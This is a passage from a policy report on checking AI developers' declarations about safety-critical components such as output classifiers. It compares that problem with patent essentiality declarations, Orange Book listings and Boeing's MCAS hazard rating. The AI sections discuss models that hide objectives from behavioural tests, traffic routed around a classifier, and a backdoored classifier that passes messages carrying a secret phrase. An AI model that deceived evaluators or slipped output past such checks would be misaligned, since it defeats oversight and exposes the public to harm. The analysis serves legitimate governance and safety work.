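A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a fingerprint of its classifier's weights, runs the classifier on a message, and generates a mathematical proof that the classifier with that fingerprint produced the verdict. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof takes a lot of computation to produce, and Schnabl and colleagues describe the existing method for AI models as orders of magnitude slower. At that speed a company could not prove every verdict, but it might prove a few disputed ones. The proof would also show only that the calculation was done correctly, so it would be just as valid for a classifier that let every weapons request through.

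### A genuine classifier that makes no difference

An enclave has the same limitation. If the chatbot maker's output classifier is redundant, the company can still register it, run it unaltered and produce a valid attestation for every message.

Traffic can also bypass a genuine classifier. Suppose a classifier cuts the number of dangerous answers from 600 to 60 when all traffic passes through it. If 30% of the dangerous requests arrive through a business interface that skips it, the number falls only to 222, a much smaller reduction than a test on the consumer app would suggest. Once attackers discover the gap, most of them will use it, and the benefit could fall close to zero. The attestations would remain accurate because they cover only the messages that reach the enclave.

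Putting the routing rules on the register helps only if those rules control the traffic. A server outside the enclave could divert messages before they reached it, or ignore the classifier's output. To prevent this, the enclave would have to contain both the classifier and the step that releases the answer. Users' software could then reject any answer without a valid attestation, much as in Schnabl and colleagues' design. That would protect honest customers from a careless company, but someone who wanted weapons advice would accept an answer without an attestation.

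A reviewer therefore needs to look for bypasses directly. One way is to open ordinary accounts on every product that uses the model and send requests that the registered classifier is known to block. Another is to compare the number of answers the company billed for with the number of attestations it can produce. If it billed for ten million answers and has seven million attestations, it should explain the other three million.

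### What outside tests cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu's point that behavioural tests can't rule out hidden objectives is part of a wider argument about regulation. They describe an "audit gap", in which verifying the claims that governments now rely on requires more access than outside verifiers get. They classified 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and discuss seven in detail. None of the seven fully matched its claims to the available access. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, did worst, and Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme came closest. They rated Article 55 of the EU's AI Act in between, because wider access for evaluators could close its gap.

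Their argument that governments demand such proof is open to question. They acknowledge that a developer may satisfy a law with its own documents even when nobody can independently verify the claim, so the "demand" is partly their interpretation of what the law would need to achieve its purpose. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts.

Their argument about testing is stronger, but it depends on how well a model hides its objectives. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a reviewer runs 500 independent tests on a model. If a hidden objective shows up in one test in 100, a model that has one will pass all 500 less than 1% of the time, so passing would cut the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to below 0.1%. If it shows up in only one test in 10,000, the model will pass about 95% of the time, and the probability will stay close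 to 10%. Passing behavioural tests can therefore be good evidence against clumsy deception, but it is almost no evidence against skilful deception. A reviewer who doesn't know how well a new model can hide its objectives can't tell which case applies.

Seth and Sankarapu want reviewers to look inside the model as well. In one experiment they cite, a probe that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe would flag about 100 honest answers for each deceptive one. They also cite a game in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding its hidden objective than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the game doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

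They propose a pilot in which a developer supports a specific claim, such as that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects when a request calls for a refusal;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones its refusals depend on;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

A verifier would repeat the work inside an enclave, using pass marks set beforehand, and publish the result whatever it was. Proponents of this approach say the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be as fragile as the tests it supplements, because a probe can give the right answers without detecting what keeps the model safe. They reply that three separate methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. They would reconsider if ordinary tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely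 before release, or if the internal methods proved no better.

Another objection, which matters more for a register of components, is that developers can put controls around a model that limit the harm it does, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this is a separate question from whether the model is trustworthy. That is true, but a declaration about a classifier concerns only the control. The chatbot maker's claim that its classifier blocks weapons advice can be true even if the chatbot has hidden objectives. The claim is false if the chatbot can get advice past the classifier, for example by writing it in code, and a reviewer can test this by training a model to try.

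But the classifier is itself a trained model and could have hidden behaviour. Suppose an engineer trained it to let through any message containing a secret phrase. The classifier would do well in a removal test unless an attacker happened to find the phrase, and attestation would confirm that the company was running exactly this classifier everywhere. The case for internal evidence is therefore strong here, and the pilot might be easier to run on the classifier than on the chatbot's main model. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and small-scale versions of the disabling experiment on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not the full programme on the largest models.

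## What happened when patent declarations went unchecked?

Patent owners have declared the status of their own patents for decades, and their record gives some idea of what might happen with an unchecked register of AI components. Telecoms companies tell standards bodies which of their patents are essential to a technical standard, and drug companies tell the US medicines regulator which patents cover their drugs. The standards bodies and the regulator publish these declarations without checking whether they are true.

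### Declaring a patent essential

A technical standard, such as 4G or Wi-Fi, is a published specification that lets products from different companies work together. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention. Suppose a company patents a method for passing a call from one phone mast to the next, and the 4G specification requires that method. Every maker of 4G phones then needs a licence from that company, which could charge a very high price or refuse to grant one.

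Standards bodies try to prevent this while they are still writing the standard. *Pilot Study for Essentiality Assessment of Standard Essential Patents* (Bekkers, Henkel and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, describes the usual procedure. Companies that help write the standard must declare any patent they believe is, or may become, essential. The body asks them to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. If an owner refuses, the body writes the standard so that following it doesn't require the patent.

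Because companies declare early, many declarations turn out to be wrong without anyone having lied. The final standard may leave out the technology that the company proposed, or the patent office may grant a narrower patent than the company applied for. The standards body tolerates these errors because it mainly wants to avoid discovering too late that a standard requires a patent nobody can license, so it would much rather have a list that is too long than one that is too short.

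The long list becomes a problem when companies use it to negotiate licences. According to Kluwer Patent Blog's *What to expect from the European Commission’s Group of Experts* (2020), negotiators tend to presume that a declared patent is essential, which leaves the phone maker to show that it isn't. *Mallinson on essentiality checks and patent counting* (2022) quotes experts who say that the number of patents believed to be essential can also guide the negotiations. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) estimates that royalties in mobile telecoms total €14–18 billion a year. Since nobody checks the declarations, an owner can therefore benefit from declaring a doubtful patent at very little risk.

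The European Commission put the number of declared patent families at about 75,000 in 2021, after a sixfold increase in ten years. (A family is the set of patents that protect one invention in different countries.) Some of this growth probably reflects new technology rather than the declaration of inessential patents. At ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, 37% of the families declared by early 2019 dated from 2017 and 2018, when work on 5G was intense.

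Patent owners can also have a reason to deny that a patent is essential, much as an aircraft maker may prefer a low hazard rating for its software. Innovatio sued coffee shops, hotels and other businesses for using Wi-Fi, relying on 444 patent claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent protects). It argued that only 276 were essential. The promise of reasonable terms would not have covered the rest, so Innovatio could have charged more for them. The businesses' suppliers replied that all 444 were essential, and the court agreed.

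### How many declared patents are essential?

Kluwer Patent Blog reports that several studies cited by the Commission in 2017 found between 10% and 50% of declared patents to be essential on a strict assessment. Bekkers and colleagues reviewed individual estimates and found a similar spread, with 20% in a study by Goodman and Myers, 35% in one by PA Consulting and about 56% in two by the Cyber Creative Institute. These studies covered different standards, periods and samples, so some of the disagreement is expected. But most neither compared their results with a reliable benchmark nor had two people assess the same patent to see whether they agreed. *Patent landscaping studies and essentiality checks* also notes that some studies follow strict and transparent protocols while others are much less rigorous.

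Two court cases decided in 2017, one in England and one in California, provide more detail. To set a fair royalty for one patent owner, each court needed an estimate of how many essential patents existed in total. The parties hired experts to make the estimate, starting from the patents declared to ETSI.

| Who paid the experts | Patents reviewed | Time per patent | Judged essential |
|---|---|---|---|
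| Huawei, sued by Unwired Planet | All 7,077 relevant 4G families | About 30 minutes | 35.8% |
| Unwired Planet | 38 and 30 families from two large owners of 4G patents | 5–6 hours | At most 15.9% and 9.4% |
| TCL, in a dispute with Ericsson | 2,600 families, sampled from 7,106 for 2G, 3G and 4G | About 20 minutes | 47.9% |

The quick reviews produced much higher figures than the slow one. One reason may be that Huawei's reviewers counted a patent as essential unless they found a clear reason to exclude it, which is hard to do in half an hour. But each result also suited the party paying for it. Huawei and TCL make phones, so they benefited from a large total, which makes the other side's patents a smaller share. Unwired Planet owned patents and wanted a small total. Its expert also left out optional features of the standard, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from the time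 spent, the definition of "essential" or the client's interests.

Neither court fully accepted the experts' figures. The English judge chose a number about halfway between the two sides' figures, equivalent to roughly 26%. The Californian judge reduced TCL's figure for US patents from 44.5% to 39.4%, though an appeal court later set the judgment aside because Ericsson had been denied a jury trial. Both judges considered the assessments flawed but good enough to use.

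The rate may also differ between companies. Baron and Pohlmann note that studies have often found large differences between owners, and Bekkers and colleagues report that one of the two companies in the Unwired Planet sample had a rate 69% higher than the other. But the samples were only 38 and 30, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If the differences are real, a careful company loses out when negotiators count declarations, because its rivals' over-declaring makes its share look smaller.

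Most declared patents are probably not essential, but nobody knows the proportion with any precision. If developers benefited from declaring AI components safety-critical, an unchecked register could also end up with many wrong entries, though the number can't be predicted from the patent figures.

### Can experts tell which patents are essential?

The European Commission asked Bekkers and colleagues to find out whether a large-scale checking system was feasible. They recruited 28 assessors, including examiners from patent offices across Europe, patent attorneys and engineers. The assessors made 205 assessments of 45 patents for 3G and 4G, spending just under seven hours on each. The researchers removed names and patent numbers so that assessors couldn't look up the answer.

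Courts have ruled on very few patents, so there is no certain answer to check such assessments against. The researchers instead compared them with the decisions of patent pools, which assess each patent before admitting it. About half of the patents were in a pool.

The patent office examiners agreed with the pools in 74% of 109 assessments. Some assessments used a claim chart, a document in which the patent's owner matches each part of a patent claim to a passage in the standard. Agreement was 83% with a chart and 67% without one. The difference was statistically significant at the researchers' 10% threshold but not at the more common 5% threshold. Owners naturally write charts to make their patents look essential, but a chart saves the assessor from searching a very long specification.

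The examiners wrongly rejected 17% of the patents that were in a pool and wrongly accepted 38% of those that were not. The higher rate of wrong acceptances matters a great deal when most declarations are false. Suppose 300 of 1,000 declared patents are essential. At these error rates, the examiners would accept about 248 of the 300 and 264 of the other 700. They would report that 51% of the patents were essential instead of 30%, and more than half of the patents they accepted would not be essential.

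That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because some of the non-essential patents in the experiment were unusually hard to assess. Their owners had thought them good enough to submit to a patent pool, which rejected them. An ordinary list of declarations would include many easier cases. Bekkers and colleagues also expect assessors to do better with training, specialisation and permission to consult colleagues.

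But the figures may also overstate agreement somewhat. The researchers discarded 22 assessments of five patents on which assessors had mostly disagreed with the pool, because they suspected their information about the pool's decision was unreliable. This was a reasonable precaution, but including those assessments would lower agreement across the whole experiment from about 73% to roughly two-thirds.

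### The European register that never opened

Bekkers and colleagues concluded that a checking system was feasible and recommended that policymakers consider three designs:

- check every patent declared to a standards body;
- check only the patents that owners submit, with a claim chart;
- check the submitted patents and a representative sample of the declared ones.

The first option would give the fullest picture but need the most work. In February 2019, ETSI's list yielded 8,320 European patents to check. At seven hours each, this would take about 58,000 hours, or roughly 36 years of work for one person. Patent pools typically charge €5,000–10,000 to assess a European patent, so checking them all would cost €42–83 million, which is less than 1% of one year's mobile royalties.

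Assessing a random sample of 400 patents would be far cheaper, costing €2–4 million at the same prices. It would estimate the overall share of essential patents to within about five percentage points, not counting the assessors' mistakes. It would not show which companies over-declare, because 148 companies had declared patents to ETSI and each would need its own sample. It also would not help a phone maker decide whether a particular patent outside the sample was essential.

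A finding also needs some legal weight to settle a dispute. None of the existing checks that Bekkers and colleagues examined gives a patent formal legal status as essential, except where the parties have agreed to it by contract, as in a patent pool. Anyone who disagrees with a result can still go to court. Even so, an independent finding could shift the burden of argument in a negotiation and give a judge better evidence than the experts hired by each side.

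In 2023 the European Commission proposed a law to create such a system. Linklaters' *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates* describes an EU-wide register of standard-essential patents with random essentiality checks. A new competence centre at the EU Intellectual Property Office would have run it, according to Pinsent Masons. Well beyond checking declarations, the proposal included procedures for setting the total royalty for a standard and a process for determining a fair rate, which patent owners would have had to start before suing in EU courts.

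Supporters argued that manufacturers could not tell how many patents they needed to license or what price was fair. The European Commission was especially concerned about smaller companies, because cars, electricity meters and medical devices increasingly use standards that once mattered mainly to phone makers. It estimated that licence negotiations take three years on average and that a lawsuit can add one to two and a half years. Public information about which patents are essential might shorten both.

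Critics doubted the system would work in practice. Pinsent Masons' patent lawyers noted concern about how anyone would carry out the new requirements, and Mallinson insists that information on essentiality must be unbiased and precise enough for its intended use. The pilot's error rates give Mallinson's objection some support, because an official but wrong finding could do more harm than an unchecked declaration that everyone knows to distrust. Patent owners also had reason to object to another step before they could sue, since patents last at most 20 years and standards can take years to become widely used.

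Members of the European Parliament backed the proposal, but too few national governments in the Council supported it. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to Hibbert's *The EU SEP Regulation*. ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* reports that Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, explained the decision by saying that Europe needed less bureaucracy and more space for innovation. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

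Parliament took the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice over the withdrawal. Euronews (2025) reports that members approved the legal action in November by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions, and the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation* records that a summary of the case appeared in January 2026. The Commission had said that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Marks & Clerk's *The European Parliament takes on the Commission over SEP reform* explains that, under a 2015 ruling, the Commission must support a withdrawal with "cogent evidence". Even if Parliament wins, the governments that blocked the proposal will probably still oppose it.

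The withdrawal is weak evidence against sampling checks, because nobody ran them and the proposal combined them with controversial rules on royalties. A modest system for checking declarations about AI components could be easier to pass if it did not also decide what each declaration was worth.

Since April 2018, Japan's patent office has offered a voluntary advisory opinion on whether a patent is essential, but by March 2020 nobody had used it. Bekkers and colleagues suggest that the admission criteria were too strict and the test too narrow, and that an opinion on a single patent was of little use to companies negotiating over hundreds. Japan had revised the procedure in June 2019 to make it more attractive.

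### Patent pools check before they admit

Patent pools have practical reasons not to rely on declarations. Competition law lets owners combine patents that complement each other, but not patents on competing technologies. Essential patents pass this test because a manufacturer needs all of them. Most pools also divide royalties according to the number of essential patents each member contributes, so counting a nonessential patent reduces the other members' shares.

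Bekkers and colleagues interviewed the administrators of five patent pools or people closely involved in them. An owner submits a granted patent and a claim chart, and pays for the assessment. The pool sends both documents to an outside specialist, usually a law firm that does not work for or against the owner. The assessor spends two to three days checking whether each part of the patent claim matches the standard. Most pools allow a rejected owner to appeal. None of the five uses sampling, and several interviewees believed that competition law requires pools to assess every patent.

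The administrators reported rejecting between almost none and 10% of the patents submitted, even though many declared patents are not essential. The low rate is more likely due to owners filtering their own patents first than to lenient assessors. An owner that has to write a detailed claim chart and then pay thousands of euros has little reason to submit a patent it expects to fail. The entry check therefore probably keeps out many more weak patents than the assessors see.

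Some pools also let members challenge each other's patents, but members rarely do because they fear starting a "challenge war". Large AI developers might well show similar restraint if each had a few doubtful components on a register, since none would want to be the first to contest a rival's declaration. A register that depended on competitors to report false declarations could then look more accurate than it was.

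### The Orange Book

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of approved drugs and their patents, known as the Orange Book, and lists the patents as each drug's maker declares them. A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic version before a listed patent expires has to argue that the patent is invalid or that its product doesn't infringe it. Crowell & Moring's *Only Drugs Allowed* explains that the original maker can then sue immediately, which automatically delays approval of the generic for 30 months. A patent that should never have been listed can therefore help keep a competitor off the market. The Federal Circuit, the US appeal court for patents, has said that this delay may create "significant incentives to improperly list patents".

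The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, began a campaign against improper patent listings in the Orange Book with a policy statement in September 2023. Foley & Lardner report that it later challenged more than 100 listings for inhalers, eyedrop bottles and autoinjectors. Brattle's *Federal Circuit Affirms Device Patent Delisting in Teva v. Amneal* (2025) summarises the agency's argument that a device patent doesn't belong in the Orange Book if its claims never mention a drug.

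The issue reached the Federal Circuit in a case about ProAir HFA, an asthma inhaler made by Teva. Teva had listed five patents on parts of the inhaler, in particular the counter that shows how many doses are left. When Amneal applied to sell a generic version, Teva sued, and Amneal asked the court to order the patents off the list. Cooley's *Teva v. Amneal Ruling Interprets Orange Book Listing Statute* (2025) reports that the court sided with Amneal in December 2024, ruling that a listed patent must claim the approved drug, which means claiming "at least the active ingredient".

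Teva had argued, in effect, that a patent claims a drug if selling the drug would infringe the patent. The court replied that infringing and claiming are separate legal requirements, according to Sterne Kessler's *Teva Branded Pharm. Prods. R&D, Inc. v. Amneal Pharms*. A dose counter can be part of the product even if its patent doesn't claim the medicine. Similarly, a component can play some part in a chatbot's safety without being critical to it.

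The court refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and in May the FTC challenged more than 200 listings by Teva and several other companies. By 10 December, Teva had asked the FDA to remove more than 200 listings, and the FTC says the other companies had withdrawn most of their disputed listings. The FTC expects the removals to help generic versions of more than 30 products for asthma, diabetes, severe allergic reactions and chronic lung disease. *Teva to Have ‘Improper Patent Listings’ Removed After Probe* (Borter, 2025) reports that Teva also agreed to pay $35 million to settle an antitrust lawsuit over inhalers.

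Disputes corrected many false declarations, but slowly. More than two years passed between the FTC's policy statement and Teva's request, and the FDA stayed out of the dispute, according to FDA Law Blog's *What's in a Claim?* (2025). Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the list was public, a generic maker stood to earn a lot from a successful challenge, and a government agency was willing to pursue the remaining listings. Nobody knows how many improper listings remain for drugs that attract less competition.

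The court's simple rule also helped. Anyone with the text of a patent can usually check whether it claims the active ingredient, without visiting a factory or running an experiment. Haug Partners expect arguments over patents that cover an ingredient without naming it, but most of the inhaler patents were probably easy to judge after the ruling.

### A patent pool for AI

The AI industry's own patent pool, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL, 2026), launched on 8 April 2026. Its founders are Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Members grant each other non-exclusive licences to patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and on related software and services. In late May it was still seeking more members, according to *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026).

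SAIL does not appear to check what its members contribute. A detailed report on the launch, ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, describes the licences and day-to-day management but mentions no assessment of individual patents. It also says that the companies involved have acquired or filed more than 33,000 patents since 2019. That figure covers all their patents from those years, including some that may have nothing to do with AI models, so it does not measure what SAIL licenses.

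SAIL may not need an assessment. Telecoms pools need one partly because they divide royalties by counting patents. If SAIL's members mainly want protection from lawsuits by other members, an irrelevant patent in the pool does no harm and earns its owner nothing. Assessors would also struggle to know what to compare the patents with. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) points out that AI, unlike telecoms, has no standards body that agrees how systems should work together. SAIL is therefore not a precedent for verifying declarations about AI components, even though AI developers run it.

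### There is no standard for safety-critical components

The comparison with patents fails at the same point. An assessor checks whether a patent is essential to a standard by comparing two finished documents. Bekkers and colleagues treat this as a yes-or-no question that nobody can answer until the standard is final and the patent is granted. Once a patent is essential, it almost always stays essential, because new versions of a standard usually add features without removing old ones.

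No published document specifies what a chatbot needs in order to be safe, so a reviewer can't look up whether a weapons classifier is required. Whether a component is safety-critical also depends on the unit of harm, the cut-off and the rest of the system, so a new model could make a correct declaration out of date within months.

A removal test also requires access to the company's system, whereas an assessor can judge a patent from an office in another country, using public documents and perhaps a claim chart. But a removal test produces a measurement that another team can repeat, while two patent examiners may read the same sentence differently. Reviewers of AI components might therefore disagree more about which test to run than about its result.

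A register could reduce that problem by publishing its own criterion. For example, it could define a classifier as safety-critical if removing it at least doubles the number of harmful answers to a specified set of requests. The developer would then submit the equivalent of a claim chart, setting out the harm, the test conditions and the result, and a reviewer could check it against the criterion. The register would have to update the requests as models and attacks changed, and make existing declarations expire with each update.

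## What happened when an aircraft maker rated the hazard of its own software?

An aircraft maker can gain by understating the hazard of its own software, because a lower hazard rating brings less scrutiny. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. It repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that crashed, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had rated this kind of malfunction as "major", the second-lowest of four categories.

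### How aviation rates a failure

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and rates the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, examined how Boeing did this for MCAS. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), says a failure rated major might make the plane harder to control, remove a backup or add to the crew's workload. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and how equipment, procedures and training must address it. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the lower rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments of MCAS.

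Ratings apply to failures rather than components, so one system can have several. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives some of the figures for MCAS. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor and allowed it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The limit for a hazardous MCAS failure was 1 in 10 million, but Boeing factored in the 1 in 1,000 chance that the plane would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the software itself could fail one time in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The review team did not consider this approach standard.

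A removal test would have revealed little of the danger. The plane might not have met the handling rules without MCAS, but the team saw nothing unsafe in a short simulator session at high speed with the software off. The danger came from MCAS acting when it shouldn't, the sort of risk that the EU AI Act's failure test is meant to catch.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The plane had two such sensors, but a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

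The major rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement, correct it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. The NTSB notes that these assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing also had pilots try out the malfunction in a simulator, but its engineers simulated only the tail movement and not the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts at once could affect pilots.

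The assumed reaction time was also optimistic. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to notice a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. On the Ethiopian flight, the first movement lasted nine seconds, which at the same rate would have moved the tail about 2.4 degrees. The captain began to correct it about three seconds after it ended. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. It cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

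Still, the assumptions had some basis. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, cut power to the tail's electric motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently also cut the power, but the plane was already pitching down so strongly that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Judging by the flight data, they later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

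A declaration about an AI component can contain the same kind of assumption. Suppose the chatbot maker says its weapons classifier isn't critical because staff review suspicious conversations within ten minutes. A reviewer should ask whether staff could still meet that limit if the fault that disabled the classifier also sent them thousands of false alarms.

### How MCAS changed after Boeing rated it

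Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 it decided to extend the software to low speeds to improve the plane's behaviour near a stall. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the changes significantly increased MCAS's ability to push the nose down. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said MCAS went "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

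According to the NTSB, when Boeing reconsidered the rating, pilots assessed the revised software in a simulator, and the company concluded that the hazard classification had not changed. But none of Boeing's simulator tests covered the combined alerts from a faulty sensor, so the reassessment had the same main weakness as the original.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's low-speed role. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Anyone relying on the certification plans would have been judging an older and weaker version of MCAS. A reviewer would have a similar problem if a register entry described a classifier that the company had since replaced.

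### What the FAA knew and what it had delegated

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Some Boeing engineers approved documents and checked compliance on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office oversaw them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and more as the project went on. The FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those as well.

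The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General later investigated who had known about the changes to MCAS. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that FAA test pilots knew the software had been made more powerful, but the FAA engineer who reviewed its safety assessment did not know this when he recommended delegating oversight to Boeing. Boeing also had an analysis that described a failure of the sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely, and the FAA never received it. According to Insurance Journal, the FAA representative who approved removing MCAS from the pilot manuals had not heard about the changes either.

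The FAA office was also very small for the job, with 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and found that internal procedures made it harder for them to contact the agency directly. The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which seems plausible but can't be tested.

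### Mistake or concealment?

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It attributed a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limits in the FAA's guidance and processes, and found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

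Democrats and Republicans interpreted the events differently. Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and an FAA too close to the company it regulated. They argued that the rules needed repair if a plane that complied with them could crash twice. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the factors they identified. Two senior Republicans on the committee emphasised instead that the FAA had followed its process and that its assumptions needed re-evaluation, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*.

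In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change to MCAS. The admission concerned training rather than the hazard rating. Boeing's engineers could have rated the hazard "major" honestly, because FAA guidance allowed the assumptions behind that rating. A reviewer who looked only for lies could therefore have missed the error. Reviewers of AI components should likewise test a developer's assumptions even when they have no reason to doubt its good faith.

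It also matters who runs the test. Senate Commerce Committee staff alleged that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to submit safety-critical information to the FAA, even if the agency has delegated other work to them. This includes information on any system that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the crew, and on failures the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. The rule about automatic systems would have applied to MCAS whatever its rating. A rule based only on the manufacturer's rating would have missed a malfunction that Boeing rated as major, which is less severe than hazardous.

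The Act also generally requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety review of a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. This requirement would help less in a case like MCAS, because it applies only once someone has recognised how serious the failure could be.

According to the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026), the agency issued an interim policy on the disclosure duty in November 2023, nearly three years after the Act passed, and another notice in March 2026. In a separate proposal for a permanent rule, the FAA said that companies with certified aircraft already submit much of the required information, but would have to identify it specifically as safety-critical. Different FAA staff had received separate pieces of information about MCAS, and clearer labelling might have helped them see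 its importance.

Two of the Inspector General's later audits offer little evidence about how the disclosure duty has worked. The first, from February 2021, came only two months after the Act passed. The second, according to HSToday, examined the FAA's risk assessments after the crashes and the MAX's return to service. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, but two were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rules for certifying changed versions of older aircraft, and the other was to formalise the role of the group that evaluates pilot training.

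The Act requires disclosure to the FAA, not to the public. Airline pilots had the strongest reason to question the MCAS rating, but their manuals didn't mention the software. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* now lists some of the plane's safety analyses among records from the years after the crashes. A register that relied on outsiders to dispute declarations would have to publish enough information for them to do so, including each rating's main assumptions and the version it applies to.

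### The case for delegation

Regulators need manufacturers' expertise. An office of 45 people could not repeat the work of 1,500, and Boeing's engineers knew the MAX far better than anyone at the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that most aviation authorities commonly delegate, and that delegation with adequate oversight doesn't in itself make flying less safe. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress, notes that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate.

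The safety record before the MAX also supports this view. Hart wrote that worldwide there had been about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that only one passenger had died on US airlines in more than ten years. These figures can't show how much delegation contributed, since better engines, training and air traffic control also make flying safer. They are also weaker evidence for the arrangement at Boeing, because the review team found that the FAA did not appear to commonly let companies accept their own certification plans.

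The case against letting developers rate their own components is weaker than it might seem from the crashes. The FAA's mistake was delegating work on a system it didn't understand. A register could rely on the chatbot maker's engineers for most of the technical work if its own staff knew enough to notice a bad assumption and had the authority to demand a new test.

### How aircraft differ from AI components

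An airliner can't legally carry passengers without certification, but a register might not have legal force. Aircraft manufacturers and regulators also share a severity scale and numerical limits on how often failures may happen. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. If one company called a classifier's failure "major" and another called it "hazardous", a reviewer could not assume that they meant different amounts of harm.

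Aircraft parts mostly fail by accident, so engineers can reasonably estimate how often they will fail. But people deliberately look for weaknesses in a classifier. A prompt that gets past it might turn up only once in 10,000 random attempts, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. A probability limit borrowed from aviation could therefore be badly misleading.

AI components also change faster. MCAS was expanded beyond what its documents described during a certification project that took almost five years, whereas the chatbot maker might replace its classifier several times in one year. Mistakes in AI components may be harder to discover, too. Investigators can often use flight recorders to learn what happened in a crash, but a company may never find out that its classifier let someone obtain weapons advice.

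Outsiders can probe a chatbot from ordinary accounts and publish what gets past its safeguards, whereas no passenger could have tested MCAS.

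## Should declarations be checked at registration or only when disputed?

An authority that checks every declaration before accepting it will spend much of its effort on entries that nobody would have questioned. If it waits for disputes instead, a false entry will stand until somebody has the knowledge and motive to object. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on declarations about AI components. The best evidence comes from patents, where scholars have argued since at least 2001 over whether to examine applications more carefully or let the courts correct mistakes.

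### What each approach offers

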